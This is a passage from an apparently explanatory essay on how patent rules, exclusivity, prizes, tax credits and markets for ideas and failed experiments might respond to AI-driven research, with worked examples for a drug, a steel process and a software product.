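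De Rassenfosse and colleagues consider what would happen if AI made every potentially useful compound known. The first company to file for a patent would then have contributed nothing, but somebody would still have to pay for trials. They suggest auctioning the exclusive right to test and sell each drug, much as governments auction radio frequencies, though they haven't analysed the idea carefully.

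The maker of a competing drug might win the auction and leave the right unused. To prevent this, the government could set a deadline for starting trials. It could also give the right to whichever qualified company asked for the fewest years of exclusivity, so that patients, as well as the treasury, benefited from the competition.

### Prizes, grants and tax credits

With only five years of exclusivity, the $64 million drug falls $14 million short of recovering its cost. A 25% tax credit on the full cost would pay the company $16 million, enough to close the gap. But it would also pay $6 million to a company whose $24 million project would earn $50 million anyway. Officials could instead give a grant only to the first company, but they would have to know which company needs the money, and both have reason to say they do.

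The sponsor of a prize pays only for success and can require the winner to let anyone make the product. The price can then fall immediately to the cost of production. But the sponsor has to decide what success is worth, and the firm has to finance the research until it wins.

Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, adapt several such schemes to AI systems that do research with little supervision. A government or charity could promise money for a discovery about a neglected tropical disease, and software would pay out the money automatically once someone had validated the result. Developers of treatments for such diseases could also earn vouchers that they could sell or use for priority access to public computers.

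Their main example is a payout for a new "therapeutic pathway", which may be years away from an approved drug. If validation means only laboratory tests, the sponsor pays for the stage that AI is making cheaper and leaves the expensive trials unfunded. A promise to buy a set number of doses of an approved drug would be more useful.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose paying for basic discoveries once their value is clear. A laboratory could sell investors a share of any future reward and use the money to keep working. But nobody has a good way to measure the value of a discovery, and AI systems could flood the scheme with ideas submitted on the chance of a payout. They expect the scheme to supplement public grants, which would still have to pay for experiments in advance.

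### Markets for ideas and failed experiments

Tomašev and colleagues also outline a market in which AI systems sell ideas to laboratories that can test them. A system would first record a tamper-proof digital fingerprint of its idea to prove when it had the idea. Other AI systems would bet on whether the idea was sound. A laboratory could then buy a digital token carrying rights to the idea, and the originator would automatically receive a royalty if the experiment worked. The software would need trustworthy proof of the result, so they suggest that laboratory instruments sign their measurements electronically.

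Such a market could make licensing cheaper, but a token can't create a legal right that didn't exist. For unpatented ideas, the proposal is a token that binds the buyer to a confidentiality agreement, which wouldn't bind a competitor that discovered the idea independently. If the idea is too obvious to patent, a laboratory could get it from its own AI system and pay nothing.

Their proposal for selling the results of failed experiments is more promising, because experiments remain expensive to run even when AI makes ideas easy to generate. Firms would register coded descriptions of the experiments they had run. An AI system planning a similar experiment could find the match and pay to see the result. This would partly solve Arrow's problem, because the buyer would learn that a relevant result exists without learning what it is.

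Suppose a battery company has spent $1,000 each testing 3,000 materials that failed. Selling the results for $500 each would earn it $1.5 million and save the buyer the same amount. But if the sale would help a direct competitor launch a year earlier and cost the company $10 million in profit, it will refuse. It is much more likely to sell to a firm that wants the same materials for a different purpose. A rule that forced it to share with competitors would reduce its incentive to run the tests.

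Firms could also run useless experiments to collect fees, or report false failures to mislead their rivals. Tomašev and colleagues would make sellers put down a deposit and lose it if an audit found fraud. If a fake result sells for $500 and audits catch one in 20, the deposit has to exceed $9,500 to make faking unprofitable. They acknowledge that large deposits would favour rich institutions.

### A medicine, a factory process and a program

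For a medicine like the $64 million drug, letting AI raise the bar for non-obviousness would be harmful unless the trials were funded another way. Longer exclusivity would be the best option. Continuing to judge obviousness by what would be obvious to a skilled person without AI would help too, but it would preserve unnecessary patents in every other industry.

Suppose a steelmaker spends $300,000 using AI to find a better heat treatment and $12 million making it work at full scale. The process then saves $4 million a year for as long as it stays secret. With a 10% discount rate and a 10% yearly risk of losing the secret, the savings are worth $20 million. That exceeds the $12.3 million cost without a patent, so a higher patentability bar hardly matters to the steelmaker.

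If AI raises the risk to 30%, the process is worth only $10 million and the steelmaker won't pay $12.3 million for it. Regulatory exclusivity can't help, because no regulator approves heat treatments. A patent might help, but the steelmaker would struggle to tell whether rivals were using the process in their factories. A 25% tax credit would reduce the cost to about $9.2 million, which is less than the process is worth.

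Finally, suppose a software firm spends $200,000 on a better method for scheduling delivery vans and earns $1 million before rivals catch up. The firm needs no help, so a patent would only raise prices and a tax credit would waste $50,000. The best response is to let the bar for patents rise. If AI let rivals copy the program in a week, the firm might not recover its costs, but its customers could probably have an AI system write a similar program.

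No single response suits all three cases. Letting the standard for patentability rise while lengthening exclusivity for products with expensive trials would work for the medicine and the program, but the steelmaker would still need a tax credit if relying on secrecy became too risky.

### When to act

The case for waiting is fairly strong. Firms haven't yet lost patents because of a new rule on AI. Courts can adjust the standard gradually, and in Hunt's model adjusting it too slowly does much less harm than raising it too far. A special right for AI-made inventions would be hard to withdraw once industries depended on it.

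Guidance is easier to change than legislation, which makes it less reliable for a firm planning ten years of research. *IP at a Crossroads* (Stewart, 2026) describes a system whose rules can change substantially with each administration. Stewart, who became the patent office's acting director in January 2025, wants Congress to set lasting rules on patent eligibility, challenges and remedies.

Waiting is riskier for medicines. If companies start dropping drugs in 2027 because of weak patents, the fall in approvals may not show up until the late 2030s. Officials therefore need measurements that would reveal a problem sooner:

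- **Matching applications.** Most applications stay secret for 18 months, so a firm that files for the same invention within that time probably found it independently. If the share of applications with such a match rose from 2% to 20% in a field, many patents there would be bringing inventions forward by only a short time. This would support a higher bar.
- **Drugs dropped before trials.** Companies could report confidentially how many candidates they abandon because of weak patents. A clear increase would justify longer exclusivity, especially if examiners were also refusing more drug patents because of AI.
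- **Development costs.** If AI cut the cost of trials enough for firms to recover it without a patent, longer exclusivity would be unnecessary.
- **Secrecy.** If firms said they were hiding AI-assisted results because they couldn't patent them, and others were repeating the same experiments, paying for disclosure would make more sense.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues would require applicants to disclose how much AI contributed, so that researchers could track AI-generated inventions. This rule would be easiest to enforce if the answers were confidential and couldn't affect the patent, because firms would then lose nothing by telling the truth. A survey would therefore be more useful than a new question on the application form.

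They also recommend testing reforms with randomised trials. Suppose examiners allow 60% of applications in a field, and the patent office wants to know whether giving them an AI search tool would reduce that share to 50%. A trial with about 400 applications in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the trial would measure only the effect on patents, because the firms applying would already have done their research. To measure the effect on research, the office could introduce the tool in different fields at randomly chosen dates, announce those dates several years ahead, and compare firms' research spending across the fields in the meantime.
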